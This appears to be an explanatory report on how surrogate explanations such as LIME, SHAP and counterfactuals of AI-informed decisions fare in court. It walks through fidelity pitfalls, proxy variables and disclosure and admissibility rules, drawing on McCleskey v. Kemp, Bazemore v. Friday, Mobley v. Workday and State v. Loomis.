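# Explanations from surrogate models when an AI-informed decision is contested in court

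## What a surrogate explanation is and which legal questions it meets

A surrogate explanation is an account of an AI system's decision drawn from a second, simpler model that was fitted to imitate the system. Banks, public authorities, software vendors and expert witnesses have reason to use such explanations because many of the systems that inform decisions about credit, bail, tax or employment are too complicated to read or belong to companies that keep them secret. When the person affected contests the decision, a judge has to work out what the simpler model can prove about the original system.

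In this report, the original model is the system whose output informed the decision, and the surrogate model is the imitation of it. A post-hoc explanation is any explanation computed after the decision, whether or not a surrogate produces it. Few courts have ruled explicitly on surrogates. Most of the relevant rulings concern closely related matters: a statistician's outside model of how a court system sentences, software whose code the defence could not see, and reasons that an authority assembled only after the citizen had objected.

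### Imitating a model in order to read it

Lundberg and Lee (2017) point out in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that a small model needs no explanation beyond itself. A neural network or a combination of hundreds of decision trees is too complex for anyone to follow, so explaining it requires a second, readable model that approximates it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, adds that a model can also be a "black box" because its owner keeps it secret. A court can order the owner to disclose a secret model, but disclosure won't make a complex model understandable.

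A global surrogate is one readable model for all cases, typically a small decision tree or a formula with a few weights. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* describes how to build one for car-insurance pricing by training the complicated model, recording its predictions on a new set of data, and then training a readable model on the same data to match those predictions. The last step doesn't use real outcomes, so the surrogate of a lending model is trained on whom the model refused, not on who repaid.

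A local surrogate covers one case and others very similar to it. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) gives "every applicant with an income above €100,000 gets a loan" as an example of a global explanation and "this loan failed because of a low income" as an example of a local one. An input can matter greatly across all applicants but not at all for one of them, so a good global surrogate may still explain a single refusal poorly.

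Both kinds can be built by sending inputs to the original model and recording its outputs, without looking inside it. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) reports that a language model built surrogates of 32 medical prediction models this way, in a median of 16 minutes each. On the log-odds scale, its surrogates differed from the originals by 0.126 on average, compared with 0.186 for an analyst's surrogates. It did worst on neural networks, where the lowest average R² for any model was still 0.923 (R² is the share of the variation in the original's output that the surrogate reproduces). Building a surrogate is therefore no longer much of an obstacle for a litigant who can query the system.

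### LIME

LIME is a method for fitting local surrogates, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced for any model that sorts cases into classes or predicts a number. To explain one case it goes through these steps:

1. Describe the case in readable components, such as the presence or absence of particular words in a text.
2. Generate many variations of the case, for instance 5,000, by switching components off at random.
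3. Run the original model on every variation and record the output.
4. Give each variation a weight, larger the more it resembles the real case.
5. Fit a simple model to the weighted results, usually a linear one with at most K non-zero weights.

In symbols, with f for the original model, g for a candidate surrogate from a family G of readable models, and x for the case, LIME picks

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of { L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) }

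where

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² and πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

Here z is a variation and z′ is the same variation written as on/off components. L adds up the squared disagreements between surrogate and original, and πₓ discounts variations far from the case, at a rate set by the width σ. Ω is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues rule out any surrogate with more than K non-zero weights by setting Ω to infinity. The chosen surrogate's non-zero weights are the explanation. They form a feature attribution, a list that gives each input a number for its contribution to the output.

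LIME yields a surrogate in the full sense, a fitted model g that an opponent can run on fresh inputs to count how often it is wrong. But the explainer chooses K, σ and the variations, and the result can change with those choices. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) drew straight-line approximations to a single curve at the same point, over wider and narrower ranges, and found that some sloped up while others sloped down.

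Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured two further problems. On an artificial problem, Burger fitted local surrogates around 50 borderline cases, where the original model's probability was close to one half. The average squared disagreement between surrogate and model was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.1094 close to the case itself, where the explanation has to be right. Burger also generated variations of US census records by adding random noise to five numerical fields. About 73 percent of the variations broke a physical constraint, such as a rule that a recorded capital gain cannot be negative, so a surrogate that learns from them learns partly how the original model treats people who could not exist. Using noise that preserved the correlations between the fields did not lower that percentage.

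### SHAP

SHAP borrows a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the winnings of a team among its players. The players are the inputs, and the winnings are the gap between the model's output for this person and its average output over some reference group. Write v(S) for the output to expect when one knows only the inputs in the set S. With M inputs in all, input i receives

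φᵢ = Σ over S of |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i. The bracket on the right is the change in expected output when input i joins those already known. The factorials average this change over all the orders in which the inputs could arrive.

For example, a model might estimate an applicant's probability of refusal from two inputs, income and debts. The average probability is 0.20. Knowing only this applicant's income raises it to 0.50, knowing only the debts raises it to 0.30, and knowing both raises it to 0.90. If income is added first, it contributes 0.30 and the debts then contribute 0.40. If the debts are added first, they contribute 0.10 and income then contributes 0.60. Averaging the two orders attributes 0.45 to income and 0.25 to debts, which add up to the 0.70 difference between the applicant's probability and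 the average. These attributions are relative to a reference point, the group whose average is 0.20. Comparing the applicant with approved applicants only would start from a different number and could rank the inputs differently.

Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, proved that Shapley values are the only additive attribution with three properties. The contributions sum to the output (local accuracy); an absent input gets zero attribution (missingness); and if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other inputs are present, its attribution does not fall (consistency). This is a reason to prefer Shapley values to ad hoc weights, but the theorem only concerns how to divide a total. An attribution can have all three properties without showing what would have happened had the applicant earned more.

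SHAP is partly a surrogate method. The number of subsets doubles with each input, so a model with 30 inputs has over a billion, and software has to approximate. Kernel SHAP, the version that works for any model, evaluates a sample of subsets and fits a weighted linear regression to the results, giving the most weight to subsets that contain almost none or almost all of the inputs. Like a surrogate, this regression is a simple model fitted to the original's outputs. But its inputs are on/off switches for one person's data, and the method forces it to match the original only when all the switches are on or all are off. An expert who testifies that the contributions "add up exactly to the score" is describing a constraint the method imposes, not evidence that the regression imitates the original model well anywhere else.

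Other ways of estimating Shapley values fit no regression. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists methods that sample combinations of inputs, and methods for particular types of model. These produce post-hoc explanations without fitting a surrogate, although Lundberg and Lee call every additive attribution an "explanation model". The choice of approximation also affects accuracy. In *Estimating Shapley Values for Explainable AI via Richer Model Approximations*, Witter, Liu and Musco replaced the linear fit with decision trees plus a correction. Across eight datasets, the average error was 3.8 times lower than Kernel SHAP's with the same number of samples.

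### Explanations that need no imitation

A counterfactual explanation states which change in the inputs would have changed the decision. Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have received the loan with £45,000. One finds such an explanation by querying the original model with altered inputs until the decision changes, so it is true of that model by construction. An explanation from a local surrogate is not guaranteed to be true of the original model. In one of Wachter and colleagues' examples, a straight-line approximation predicted a score of −10 at a point where the true score was 91.5.

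The query must be run on the model as it stood on the day of the decision. Because lenders update their models, Wachter and colleagues recommend computing the counterfactual immediately or archiving a copy of the model. They also concede that several counterfactuals usually exist for one person, that somebody has to choose among them, and that none provides the statistical evidence needed for a claim of racial bias.

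Rudin would prefer that the lender use a model small enough to read, which would be its own explanation and need no surrogate. Rudin argues that for tabular data with meaningful inputs, the difference in accuracy between readable and complicated models is often negligible, contrary to the usual objection that readable models predict less well. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, Rudin reports, the competing algorithms differed by at most 1 percent. This evidence covers the sort of data most of the contested systems use, such as age, income, prior convictions and floor area. It applies less well to images and free text, and it is of little help to someone whose application a complicated model has already turned down.

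### Fidelity, and whose cases count

The usual measure of a surrogate is its fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the original model. Suppose a lender decides 1,000 applications with a complicated model and refuses 200. Its expert fits a small decision tree that matches the model on 940 applications, a fidelity of 94 percent. Of the 60 mismatches, 40 are applications the model refused.

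| Original model | Tree refuses | Tree approves | Total | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 160 | 40 | 200 | 80% |
| Approved | 20 | 780 | 800 | 97.5% |
| All | 180 | 820 | 1,000 | 94% |

People who received their loan seldom sue. Among those who were refused and might sue, the tree is wrong for one in five. It predicts approval for these 40 people, so it contains no reason for their refusal.

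The 94 percent also makes the tree look better than it is, because a surrogate that approves everyone would score 80 percent. Burger proposes reporting the improvement over such a crude reference. On a similar measure, the tree removes 140 of the reference's 200 errors, or 70 percent. Computing fidelity separately for each outcome is also an established practice. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, describes it for datasets in which one outcome is rare, so it is an ordinary request when an opponent asks for the figure on refusals.

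Fidelity can also be much lower for one group, which an overall figure does not identify. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network on California housing data from the middle 80 percent of the income range and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate reproduced about 65 percent of the variation in the network's output in that range and about the same in the richest tenth, but 29 percent in the poorest tenth.

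High fidelity also does not mean that either model is right about the world. Eshbaugh's surrogate for a network that predicts medical insurance costs reproduced 92 percent of the variation in the network's predictions but explained only 67 percent of the variation in actual costs. The network itself explained 87 percent, and a plain linear model trained directly on the costs explained 78 percent. Finding out whether the original model predicts well requires a validation study, which tests it on cases whose true answer is known.

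### A perfect match that names the wrong cause

Even a surrogate with perfect fidelity may not be faithful, because faithfulness requires that the explanation name what actually caused the output. Suppose the lender's model refuses everyone from the northern postcodes and nobody else, and that in all 1,000 applications the people from those postcodes are exactly the people with accounts at the north branch. A tree that uses only the branch will match the original model on every application, so its fidelity is 100 percent for both refusals and approvals. It is still not faithful, because the original model doesn't use the branch.

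Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove the general point with two inputs that are always equal, x₁ = x₂. The original model outputs 1 when x₂ ≥ 0 and the explanation outputs 1 when x₁ ≥ 0, so their expected disagreement over the data is zero. Here x₂ is an input that the model should not use, and x₁ is one that a reader would expect and accept. For example, x₂ could be a postcode, which can stand in for ethnicity, and x₁ a branch, which looks like routine bookkeeping.

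A surrogate can also include an input that the original model does not use. Rudin describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the available data. A surrogate could imitate this model fairly well with a rule based on race, which would wrongly suggest that the model itself uses race.

A fidelity figure calculated from the lender's own files cannot show that the branch explanation is false, because the files contain no northern resident with a southern account. To show this, someone has to invent such an applicant and query the original model, which rejects the applicant even though the tree approves them. That single query is more informative than the 1,000 matches, but it requires access to the original model, which the other side may not want to give.

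SHAP has this problem too. With 200 refusals in 1,000, the average output is 0.20, so for a refused northerner SHAP has to divide a gap of 0.80 between the inputs. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) using what the known inputs imply about the unknown ones, which gives postcode and branch 0.40 each, though the model ignores the branch. The common shortcut of treating inputs as independent gives postcode 0.80 and branch nothing. That answer is faithful to the model here, but the shortcut reaches it by running the model on combinations of postcode and branch that never occur, the same weakness that Burger measured in the census records.

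*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same gap among eleven language models, testing how far one can stand in for another. The study had the models answer yes/no questions about short passages, then deleted one sentence at a time to see which deletions shifted the answer. Between pairs of models, the median R² was 0.718 for the answers and 0.451 for the effects of the deletions, so agreement on outputs was a poor guide to agreement on causes. The gap narrowed or even reversed when the comparison took the correct answer into account. These models were also not fitted to imitate one another, so the figures do not carry over directly to a lender's tree.

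Rudin draws a stronger conclusion, which is nearly right, that a surrogate must be wrong somewhere, because otherwise it would be the original model and nobody would need the original. But according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 how to turn a combination of decision trees into a single tree that gives the same output for every possible input, including invented people. Such a tree would pass the test that the branch explanation fails, but it may be far too large for anyone to read, which brings back the original difficulty.

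### What a court asks

A contested decision raises three legal questions: what a party must disclose, what a court may admit as evidence, and what reasons the decision-maker owes to the person affected. An explanation that is good enough for one question can be useless for another.

Disclosure means giving information to the other side; US civil courts call it discovery. It can cover source code, training data, validation studies, the surrogate itself, or the chance to run queries. Vendors commonly object that this would reveal trade secrets. A court can respond with a protective order, which lets the other side inspect secret material under limits on its use. For example, the order may admit only a named expert, who works on a secured computer and may not use the material outside the case. For surrogates, the important item is access to query the original model, because without it an opponent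 cannot check the fidelity figure or test the invented northerner on that model.

When a US public body makes the decision, the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the Constitution also apply. They forbid government to deprive a person of life, liberty or property without due process of law, which ordinarily means notice of the case against them and a fair chance to answer it. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts have decided how much process is due by weighing the person's interest, the risk of error together with the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. Private lenders do not have this constitutional duty, though statutes may impose others.

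Admission concerns what the judge or jury may hear. The older US test comes from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 federal appeals ruling. As the National Academies summarise it, expert opinion based on a scientific technique was admissible only if the relevant scientific community generally accepted the technique. Some state courts still apply this test. Federal courts stopped in 1993, when the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* that the Federal Rules of Evidence do not make general acceptance a precondition for admission. Judges must instead check for themselves that expert evidence is reliable. They may still consider how widely specialists accept the technique, along with whether it can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its error rate and the standards that control its use.

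The U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) sets the current federal test for expert testimony. The party that offers an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case. Proposed Rule 707 would apply a similar test to machine output that a party offers without an expert.

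The "error rate" of the lender's tree could be 6 percent or 20 percent, depending on whose cases the expert counts, and a judge who asks only for the rate will probably hear 6 percent. A better question about the branch and the postcode, found in the committee notes to Rule 702, is whether the expert has accounted for obvious alternative explanations. The notes also stress that reliability is a lower standard than correctness, and that cross-examination is the traditional way to attack shaky evidence once it is admitted. A flawed surrogate may well reach the jury, so the opponent will need the means to show the flaw.

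The duty to give reasons comes from a different body of law: credit statutes, administrative law and, in Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Wachter and colleagues write that a person may want an explanation to understand the decision, to contest it, or to learn what would change it. In 2017 they argued that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation, but the EU's highest court has since rejected that reading. Fresz and colleagues conclude that, where such a right exists, a refused applicant needs at least a local explanation, while a dispute about a product's safety calls for a global one. They also warn that neither LIME nor SHAP guarantees a correct explanation.

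The party that must give reasons often has cause to prefer some over others. The main objection in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) is that a bank expecting a challenge has no incentive to pick the most revealing explanation the methods allow. Fidelity is little protection, since the branch and the postcode score equally well. Even an honest lender can go wrong. Its expert might properly use the 94 percent tree to describe the general pattern of its lending, but if the lender sent the same tree to one of the 40 applicants it misclassifies, that applicant would get no reason for the decision.

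## Statistical models of human decision-makers: McCleskey v. Kemp

Long before AI, US courts had to judge models of opaque human decision-makers. A jury gives no reasons for its sentence, and an employer may deny that race affects pay. Litigants therefore collected past decisions and fitted a regression, a formula that estimates the decision from the facts of each case. The best-known example is the U.S. Supreme Court case *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a challenge to a death sentence in Georgia. The justices had to decide whether a model of a whole system can establish the reason for one man's sentence. This problem is closely comparable to the one surrogate explanations raise, although the ruling is not about such explanations in the strict sense because no AI system took part in the sentence.

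### The Baldus study

In 1978 a Georgia jury convicted Warren McCleskey, a black man, of murdering a white police officer during a furniture store robbery, and sentenced him to death. He later argued in federal court that race had influenced the sentence. His main evidence was two studies by the law professor David Baldus with Charles Pulaski and the statistician George Woodworth.

The federal trial judge, Forrester (1984), described the studies' methods in *McCleskey v. Zant*. The larger study covered 2,484 people convicted of murder or voluntary manslaughter in Georgia between 1973 and 1978. The researchers drew a sample of 1,084, which included every death sentence, and weighted it to represent the whole state. Law students read the parole board's file on each case and filled in a 42-page questionnaire about the crime, the defendant, the victim and the strength of the evidence. The questionnaires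 yielded more than 500 facts per case, from which Baldus chose 230 for the largest model.

Even without a model, the death-sentence rates differed sharply with the race of the victim:

| Defendant | White victim | Black victim | All victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 22% | 1% | 4% |
| White | 8% | 3% | 7% |
| All defendants | 11% | 1% | |

Most of the black defendants had killed black victims, and those killings rarely led to a death sentence. That is the only reason the right-hand column seems to show that Georgia treated black defendants more leniently.

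Raw rates prove little, since killings of white victims might have been worse in other ways. Baldus used regression to take account of this. In its simplest form, the equation is

y = b₀ + b₁ · (white victim) + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ + U

where y is 1 for a death sentence and 0 for any other outcome, the x's are the other facts of the case, and U is whatever those facts leave unexplained. The coefficient b₁ estimates how much a white victim adds to the death-sentence rate when the other listed facts are equal. In the 230-variable model it was 0.06, or six percentage points, and the coefficient for a black defendant was also 0.06.

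The famous figure of 4.3 came from a smaller model with 39 nonracial variables. It is the ratio of the odds of a death sentence for killers of white victims to the odds for killers of black victims. The U.S. Supreme Court described killers of white victims as 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence, but a ratio of odds can differ a good deal from a ratio of probabilities. Among cases of middling severity, for instance, Baldus found death sentences in 34.4 percent of white-victim cases and 14.4 percent of black-victim cases. The probability was therefore 2.4 times as high in white-victim cases, and the odds were 3.1 times as high.

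### What the trial judge thought of the model

Forrester rejected the study, partly because of the data. The students could not answer an average of 33 items per questionnaire, and the researchers treated those unknown facts as absent. Whether the defendant had shown remorse was unknown in 913 of the 1,084 cases. Joseph Katz, an expert for the state, checked 361 cases that appeared in both of Baldus's studies and found that in half of them the two records disagreed about how many factors made the defendant eligible for the death penalty. The parole files also described each case with hindsight, rather than as the prosecutor knew it or the jury heard it.

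Woodworth reran five small models with the unknown facts filled in to favour the state, and the racial effects he reported shrank by up to a quarter. He did not report the effect for the largest of the five, so the test was inconclusive.

Judge Forrester's other main objection was that the 230-variable model predicted poorly. Its R² was between 0.46 and 0.48, from which he concluded that it "does not predict the outcome in half of the cases". This is a misreading, because R² measures the share of variation in outcomes that a model explains, not the share of cases it predicts correctly. Only about 5 percent of the defendants in the study received a death sentence. A model that assigned every defendant this average rate would have an R² of zero, yet using it to predict "no death sentence" for everyone would be correct in about 95 percent of cases.

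The objection about the low R² is stronger if the unexplained part includes serious features of the crimes that were more common when the victim was white, because omitting them would distort b₁. Woodworth believed the unexplained part consisted of quirks of individual cases, which would not have this effect. But more than 100 of the recorded variables correlated with both the victim's race and the sentence. Katz looked at killings committed during another serious felony and found 25 aggravating circumstances that were significantly more frequent with victims of one race; 23 of them were more frequent with white victims. The victim's race could therefore have stood in for severity that the questionnaire missed, much as the bank branch stood in for the postcode in the lender example. When Baldus used a model with 20 more variables and adjusted for the results of appeals, both racial coefficients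 fell from 0.06 to 0.04.

Judge Forrester pushed this argument too far by writing that if 122 of the 128 people sentenced to death had been right-handed, the regression would show discrimination against right-handed people. Right-handed people would be about as common among the defendants whom the juries spared, so the regression would not show discrimination.

A higher R² would not have saved the study either. Katz reached an R² of 0.95 with 31 variables on 100 cases, but Forrester also correctly noted that a regression with enough variables can fit well even when the data are unrelated. An expert who reports only how closely a surrogate fits the cases used to build it invites the same objection.

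### From the system to one man

McCleskey needed the models to explain his own sentence. On a scale from 0 (no death sentence) to 1 (death sentence), the 39-variable model gave his case a score of 0.52. Woodworth estimated that at this level of severity, a white victim raised the probability of a death sentence by 18 to 23 percentage points. Katz scored the same case with five other models and got 0.70, 0.75, 1.03, 0.87 and 0.85, including one score above the scale's maximum. McCleskey's score depended heavily on who had built the model. Richard Berk, a sociologist who testified for McCleskey, conceded that such models describe average effects and that statistics cannot determine whether race explained the outcome of a given case.

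The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the death sentence by five votes to four. Like the appeals court, it assumed that the study was statistically valid and did not rely on Forrester's criticisms, but it did not assume that race had actually affected any sentence. Justice Lewis Powell wrote for the majority that even a sophisticated regression could show only a risk that race had affected some decisions and a smaller risk that it had affected any particular one.

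The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment required McCleskey to prove that the decision-makers in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose, and Powell refused to infer this purpose from the study for several reasons. The figures combined the decisions of hundreds of juries, each with different members and free to consider almost anything about the crime and the defendant, so they did not reflect a single policy. The state had no practical way to rebut the figures, because the law does not let anyone call jurors to testify about their motives, and prosecutors should not have to defend old decisions years later. The record also contained a lawful explanation for the sentence, since McCleskey had committed a murder for which Georgia law allowed death. Because criminal justice depends on discretion, the majority required "exceptionally clear proof" that someone had abused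 it.

McCleskey also relied on the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishments. The majority held that the study did not show a constitutionally significant risk of racial bias, and it worried that a ruling for McCleskey would invite similar challenges to other penalties, based on characteristics other than race.

Justice William Brennan, in dissent, thought the majority had asked for the wrong kind of proof. In earlier Eighth Amendment cases, the Court had asked whether a sentencing system created too great a risk of arbitrary sentences, and had not required a prisoner to prove that his own was arbitrary. Brennan used the study to estimate that risk. In cases comparable to McCleskey's, juries imposed death on 34 of every 100 defendants with white victims and 14 of every 100 with black victims. So 20 of the 34, or 59 percent, would not have been sentenced to death if their victims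 had been black. Nobody can identify those 20, but for any one of the 34, race more likely than not made the difference.

Brennan's arithmetic is sound only if the remaining gap is an effect of race, which the majority was careful not to assume. If it is, the inability to identify the 20 is a weak answer to McCleskey, because civil courts routinely act on what is more likely than not. The majority's stronger argument is that "race" in this calculation is the combined influence of many prosecutors and juries, while the Equal Protection Clause concerns the particular people who decided his case. The evidence was weaker for prosecutors and juries separately. According to Forrester, the estimated effect on prosecutors' decisions to seek death was 21 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.06, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The estimate for jury decisions was five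 points, with a p-value of 0.37.

The Death Penalty Information Center's *35 Years After McCleskey v. Kemp* reports that Scott Phillips and Justin Marceau later followed the defendants in the Baldus study to the end of their cases and found a larger gap at that stage, a 17-fold difference in executions by the race of the victim.

### An incomplete regression that could still count

A year before *McCleskey*, the Supreme Court was much more receptive to a much simpler model. *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986) concerned the North Carolina Agricultural Extension Service, which had kept separate black and white branches until 1965 and paid its black employees less. Black employees, joined by the federal government, argued that the service still discriminated in pay, in violation of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against employment discrimination.

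The government's expert modelled salaries using race, education, tenure and job title. In 1974 the average black employee earned $331 a year less than a white employee with the same education, tenure and job title, and in 1975 the gap was $395. The model left out job performance, although an official of the service had said it helped determine salaries. It also left out differences in pay rises between counties. The appeals court held that a regression had to include every measurable variable thought to affect pay and refused to accept this one as evidence of discrimination.

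Brennan, in an opinion that all the other justices joined, called this plainly wrong. A regression that covers the major factors can help prove discrimination even if it omits others. Missing variables normally reduce its weight, not its admissibility, though some regressions may be too incomplete to admit. The employees had to show only that discrimination was more likely than not, given all the evidence. A critic who assumes that a missing variable would explain a disparity away may also be wrong. The service's own expert found a gap of $384 for 1975, and adding performance rankings increased it to $475, though a fifth of the data was then missing.

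In *Sobel v. Yeshiva Univ.* (1988), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit read *Bazemore* to require that a defendant who points to a missing factor also show that including it would weaken the disparity.

A four-variable model could succeed where a 230-variable model failed because the employees only had to show that discrimination was the employer's standard practice, not that it explained one person's salary. The U.S. Supreme Court itself contrasted the two kinds of case in *McCleskey*, reasoning that an employer is one decision-maker that applies fairly uniform criteria to a job, is responsible for the pattern in its own decisions, and can explain that pattern in court.

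### What changes when the decision-maker is software

Baldus's regression was, in effect, a global surrogate for Georgia's sentencing system, fitted to people's actual decisions. Reading McCleskey's score from it was like using a global surrogate to explain a single refusal. Nobody could have supplied the data for a local surrogate. To use LIME, Baldus would have had to present the same jury with thousands of slightly different versions of the case, including some in which the officer was black, and record the sentence each time.

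This is possible with an AI model if someone has kept the version that made the decision, and an expert then need not infer the answer from other people's cases. Much of what troubled the majority in *McCleskey* also does not apply. A single model, unlike hundreds of separate juries, applies the same rule to every applicant, and its owner can answer a statistical challenge by running the model. On those points, a lender or software vendor looks more like the employer in *Bazemore* than the State of Georgia.

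Rerunning a model still has limits as legal proof. It can show that an input changed the outcome, but not that anyone chose the input for a discriminatory purpose. Many models also never receive race as an input, so the expert has to alter inputs that correlate with race, such as a postcode or a college, and argue about which alterations are fair.

Courts seem not to have applied any of this to the explanation methods now in use. A search found no rulings on expert evidence that used SHAP, LIME or another surrogate of an AI model, though there may be some that no database includes. For now, a lawyer who wants to rely on such evidence, or exclude it, has to argue from the regression cases.

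### Getting the material for a test: Mobley v. Workday

Anyone who wants to model or rerun a hiring system first needs its data or the system itself. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, shows how difficult these can be to get. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate against job applicants. In 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claim together.

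In July 2025, according to PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit*, the plaintiffs won a ruling from Judge Rita Lin that the case included applicants whom employers had processed with HiredScore, a set of AI features that Workday had acquired. PPC Land reports that she also ordered Workday to provide, by August 20, a list of the customers that had switched those features on. The Deep Dive's *Federal Court Orders Workday to Reveal Employers in AI Hiring Discrimination Case* gives August 20 as the deadline only for proposing a timetable. A customer list identifies the employers that used the tool but does not show how it scored anyone.

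The plaintiffs did worse when they asked for evidence about the tool's effects. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that on May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results in their work. CDF Labor Law (2026) says the plaintiffs failed to obtain two key categories of evidence in this order, and describes the underlying dispute as being about who has to hand over applicant data.

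The plaintiffs do not need to prove what McCleskey had to prove. Mealey's *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the court let their disparate impact claims proceed. A disparate impact claim challenges a practice because it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, whatever its purpose, so a model of the general pattern can provide much of the proof. Privilege over Workday's own tests does not stop the plaintiffs from commissioning new ones, but their expert would need either applicant records, much as Baldus had the parole board's files, or a way to query the software, which Baldus could not do with juries.

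## Recidivism risk scores: State v. Loomis and outside models of COMPAS

A criminal defendant also usually has no access to the software when a judge consults a secret risk score. The best-known US ruling on this problem is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), which concerned COMPAS, a commercial program that rates how likely a person is to commit another crime. The court ruled on whether a defendant who cannot examine the original model still has a fair chance to dispute its output. This problem is closely comparable to the one surrogate explanations raise, though nobody offered the court a surrogate explanation of the ratings. Journalists and researchers have built surrogates of COMPAS, but these differ on the roles of race and age.

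### The scores in Loomis's case

COMPAS draws on 137 questions, which the defendant answers or officials fill in from criminal records. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, an article about risk assessment tools, cites questions about whether the defendant's parents ever went to prison and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. One model rates the risk of any new crime and another the risk of a violent one. Each gives a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high. The scores are deciles, so a 10 places someone in roughly the riskiest tenth of a comparison group but does not give the probability that this person will reoffend.

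Northpointe (now Equivant), which makes COMPAS, treats the weights as a trade secret. The company told ProPublica in 2016 that education and employment were among the factors but withheld the calculations, according to the newsroom's *Machine Bias*.

Prosecutors in La Crosse County accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk on all three scales (misconduct before trial, any new crime, violent crime). It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judge Scott Horne nevertheless cited the "risk assessment tools", along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out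 probation. He sentenced Loomis to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that due process entitled him to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he could not verify the information while the formula was secret. He also argued that the score described a group rather than him, and that COMPAS took his gender into account. His expert, David Thompson, testified that the judge could not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

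### Why access to the answers was enough

All seven justices ruled against Loomis. His argument about accuracy relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a death sentence that rested partly on a report the defence had not seen. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin replied that Loomis had the same report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions and answers about his criminal record, including 12 previous arrests, and the court said he could have corrected any wrong answers or argued that other facts made the scores unreliable.

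This reasoning covers the inputs but not what the program did with them. If Loomis had 12 previous arrests, he could confirm that number without learning how much it had raised his score. He also argued that COMPAS would fail the *Daubert* test, but the court did not consider this, because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. So nobody had to show that the method was reliable before the judge used it.

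The court largely accepted the objection about group data. It wrote that COMPAS can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual. Warren McCleskey lost because of the same gap between a general pattern and one man's case, but here the gap limited how the state could use the statistics. A sentence that rested decisively on a COMPAS score might violate due process. The score was acceptable as one factor among several because it gave the judge more information and the judge could still disagree with it.

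Because the formula was secret, the two sides could not agree on how COMPAS used gender. Loomis believed it counted as a risk factor, while the state believed the program only compared men with men and women with women. The court held that, either way, using gender made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender.

The justices then set limits. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be, and the scores may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether the offender can live safely under supervision. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report with COMPAS scores must state these limits and warn the judge that:

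- the maker has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not individuals;
- some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and the tool needs constant monitoring as populations change;
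- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court upheld Loomis's sentence because Judge Horne said afterwards that he would have imposed exactly the same one without COMPAS. Nobody could test this counterfactual explanation, since a judge's decision, like a jury's, cannot be rerun, and Horne gave it only after Loomis had objected. The court accepted it and concluded that the judge had given the scores "little or no weight". Loomis's lawyer had made this easier by conceding that he would not have challenged the same sentence had it not mentioned COMPAS.

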